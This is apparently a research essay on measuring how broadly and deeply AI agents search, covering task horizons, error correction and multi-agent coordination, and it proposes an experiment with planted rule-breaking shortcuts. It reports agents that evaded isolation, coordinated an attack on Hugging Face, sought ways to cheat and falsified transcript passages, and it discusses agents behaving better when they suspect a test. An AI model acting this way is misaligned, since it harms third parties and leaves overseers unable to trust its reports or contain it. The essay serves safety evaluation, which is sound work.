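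*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of telling a long task from an inefficient agent. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many attempts a particular agent makes. An agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at something simple has not done a long task.

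Under this definition, the agent's inefficiency no longer affects the count, but the count still depends on what is treated as one action. The checkout is one of the eight actions here, though an agent that works by clicks and keystrokes would need several. Step counts from different kinds of work are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues note that agents controlling robots can fail after a few steps, while agents on the web handle as many or more.

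Researchers also have to define the agent they are measuring. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the model from its harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. It reports that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can also change the search, for example by making the model list five options before every action. A search profile therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and measurements of the model alone may not apply to the working agent.

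### Long tasks with short plans

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon described earlier, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can finish. It does not measure how long the agent works or how many steps it foresees, although it is easily mistaken for a measure of lookahead.

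*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tests include much longer tasks than the old tests, which METR had considered unreliable for tasks above 16 hours.

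An agent can finish even a week-long task by making one short plan after another, as long as each plan usually contains some sign of progress. Its mistakes heavily affect how long a task it can finish this way.

Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, but only a 5% chance of finishing a 300-step one. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of these mistakes, the rate of fatal mistakes falls to 0.1%. It then has a 74% chance of finishing the 300-step task and an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. The task length it has an even chance of finishing has grown tenfold without any change in how far ahead it looks.

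This seems to be much of what has happened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Better reasoning could include deeper lookahead, but we can't tell how much from the time horizon.

METR's choice of tasks makes the time horizon an even weaker guide to how deeply an agent searches. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which every fix reveals a new problem. Nobody could plan that work in detail at the start, because the later problems aren't visible yet. The agent mostly needs to remember what it has tried and respond sensibly to what it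 finds.

The reverse can also happen. A chess program may look many moves ahead and be unable to finish any software task at all.

Task length also explains only part of an agent's success. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the tasks it always failed may have needed deeper lookahead, or may instead have needed knowledge it lacked.

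Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

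The same model can have very different time horizons in different settings. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a horizon of 19 minutes without a reasoning trace, which is less than a hundredth of a 40-hour week. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from being able to write, use tools and correct mistakes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to convert scores from other benchmarks to get his estimates, and some real tasks may be impossible, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But he matched the models, so a large gap would have to come from the work and the way the companies measured it.

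### Searching by acting

An agent can sometimes try an action instead of predicting what it will do. The agent in the online shop could reason about whether a correction will break the invoices, or it could make the correction in a copy of the program and run the tests. If it tries three corrections and keeps the best, it has searched three branches but written down almost no lookahead. Testing also shows the agent the true result of each correction, so it avoids the errors that build up when a planner simulates many steps with a faulty model of the world.

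Researchers could use the agent's log to draw this kind of search as a tree. A new branch starts whenever the agent restores an earlier version and does something else. Breadth would be the number of things it tries from one state, and depth the number of actions it takes before turning back. This method doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning. But the log omits options that the agent rejected without trying, and an undone change may have been an experiment or a mistake.

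An agent that searches by acting may cause harm before it discovers it, whereas a planner that foresees the harm can reject the plan before anything happens. The agent can undo some attempts by discarding a copy of a program, but it can't take back a payment or an email.

### When agents share what they find

Several agents can search more widely than any one of them if they try different things. A thousand copies that all make the same attempt have a combined breadth of one. If agents share partial results, the group can also assemble strategies that no member could have found alone.

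For example, suppose a strategy requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 0.12%. If the agents share discoveries, each discovery has to be made only once, and the chance that the group makes all three is above 99.99%. This calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, which is unlikely for copies of the same model, so the real advantage of sharing would be smaller.

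In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly.

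The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments that could teach the others something useful. One agent coordinated much of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments and raised concerns about duplicated effort. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

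In such a group, one agent may do most of the planning while others carry out short pieces of it. Measuring those others one at a time would make the group's search look shallow and narrow. Researchers would have to treat the messages between agents as part of the search tree, and record which agent proposed an option, which one tested it and which ones acted on the result.

### What each instrument can see

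Four instruments from the earlier research could each supply part of a working agent's profile.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search model fitted to behaviour | The depth that best explains the agent's choices | Rejected options; stored values that look like depth | Many choices from a limited set of actions |
| Search tree extracted from text | The options and consequences that the agent wrote down | Silent planning; whether the written plan affected the choice | Complete reasoning traces |
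| Deletion test | Whether the choice depends on a written passage | Silent planning; conclusions that survive elsewhere in the text | Complete traces, and a way to edit them and restart the model |
| Internal probe, combined with patching | Whether the network represents a later action, and whether that affects the choice | Later actions that nobody thought to look for | The model's activations |

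Outsiders can use only the first of these on many leading models, because the developers return summaries of the reasoning and keep the weights private. Fitting a search model is also difficult when nobody can list the agent's possible actions.

Researchers can restart an AI agent from exactly the same state hundreds of times, which they can't do with a person. The actions it takes across these runs show which ones come easily to it and which are rare, but not how many it considered in any one run. An action that never appears in 100 runs probably has a rate below 3%, which may not be reassuring. If its rate were one in 10,000, it would probably not appear in those 100 runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a million real runs.

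Measurements based on an agent's text can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some passages, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. When Wang and colleagues had people label why agents failed on long tasks, even the human labels agreed only fairly well (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It may be just as hard to agree on whether an agent seriously considered an option. Researchers should therefore check extracted trees against separate logs of what the agent did.

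Disagreement between measurement methods can be useful. Suppose a fitted model suggests that an agent looks six steps ahead, but its trace shows only one. The agent may be planning in ways the trace doesn't show, or it may have learned from experience that certain early actions turn out well. To distinguish these, researchers could change a distant consequence and tell the agent about it. An agent that is searching should change its first action straight away, while one that relies on stored values may not.

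### A proposed experiment

None of these instruments tests the central claim that breadth and depth affect which harmful strategies an agent finds. The following experiment could test it, but it is only a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The agent would work in a simulated office with no internet connection, using invented tools whose effects it had to learn. It would have a job to finish, an approved way to do it, and the option of reporting that it could not finish. The researchers would also plant shortcuts that break a rule, such as freeing storage space by deleting records that another team needs.

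The benefit of each shortcut would appear after two, four or eight steps. The researchers could lengthen a shortcut with a technique from Wang and colleagues, who insert steps that even an ideal agent cannot skip. The first action of each shortcut would be about the 2nd, 5th or 20th that the agent would propose. To determine this order in advance, the researchers would have each model propose actions many times in a version of the task where the shortcut leads nowhere.

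The harness would control the search. Before each real action, it would collect 2, 8 or 32 different first actions from the model and simulate each one for 2, 4 or 8 steps, following the most obvious continuation. It would then show the model the results and let it choose. Because the search branches only at the first action, even the largest setting needs only 32 × 8 = 256 simulated steps.

Some settings use the same number of simulated steps, so the researchers could vary the balance of breadth and depth without changing the total amount of search. Two of these settings use 64 steps each, and the simple model from the previous section makes opposite predictions for them.

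| Planted shortcut | 32 first actions, 2 steps each | 8 first actions, 8 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| Pays off after 2 steps, first action ranked 20th | Found | Missed |
| Pays off after 8 steps, first action ranked 5th | Missed | Found |

The researchers would count separately how often the search reached a shortcut's payoff and how often the agent then took the shortcut. If wider and deeper searches found more shortcuts but agents took no more of them, the search profile would matter less than how agents judge what they find. The tests on Mythos 5 and other recent models point in that direction.

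Nine kinds of shortcut and nine search settings make 81 combinations. Running each combination 16 times would take 1,296 runs, with 432 at each of the three depths. That is roughly enough to detect an increase from 5% to 10% in the share of runs in which agents take a shortcut. Testing whether depth matters more for long shortcuts than for short ones would take more runs.

Differences in capability would complicate the results. A weak agent might avoid a forbidden shortcut only because it can't carry it out, and a better search also finds more honest solutions. Each shortcut should therefore be paired with a permitted route that has the same length and an equally unfamiliar first action. An agent is showing restraint if it finds and uses the permitted routes but leaves the shortcuts alone, whereas finding neither would show only that its search is limited.

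The model may also look ahead silently while it proposes actions, so the harness sets only a minimum depth. Invented tools reduce this problem because the model can't foresee much about a tool it has never used.

Agents may behave better if they suspect a test, and an artificial office with unfamiliar tools could easily make them suspicious. Researchers could compare runs in which the agent mentions a test in its trace with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. A wider search might also raise suspicion by turning up more of the planted shortcuts. Agents could then take fewer shortcuts at the wide settings because they suspect a test, which would not be a reason in real work.

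Training history is the hardest confound to remove. An agent that was rewarded for something similar during training may take a shortcut out of habit, without looking ahead. The version in which the shortcut leads nowhere gives a partial check, because an agent that takes it there cannot be doing so for the payoff. With an open model, researchers could also train one copy on similar shortcuts and another on unrelated work, then run both through the same searches.
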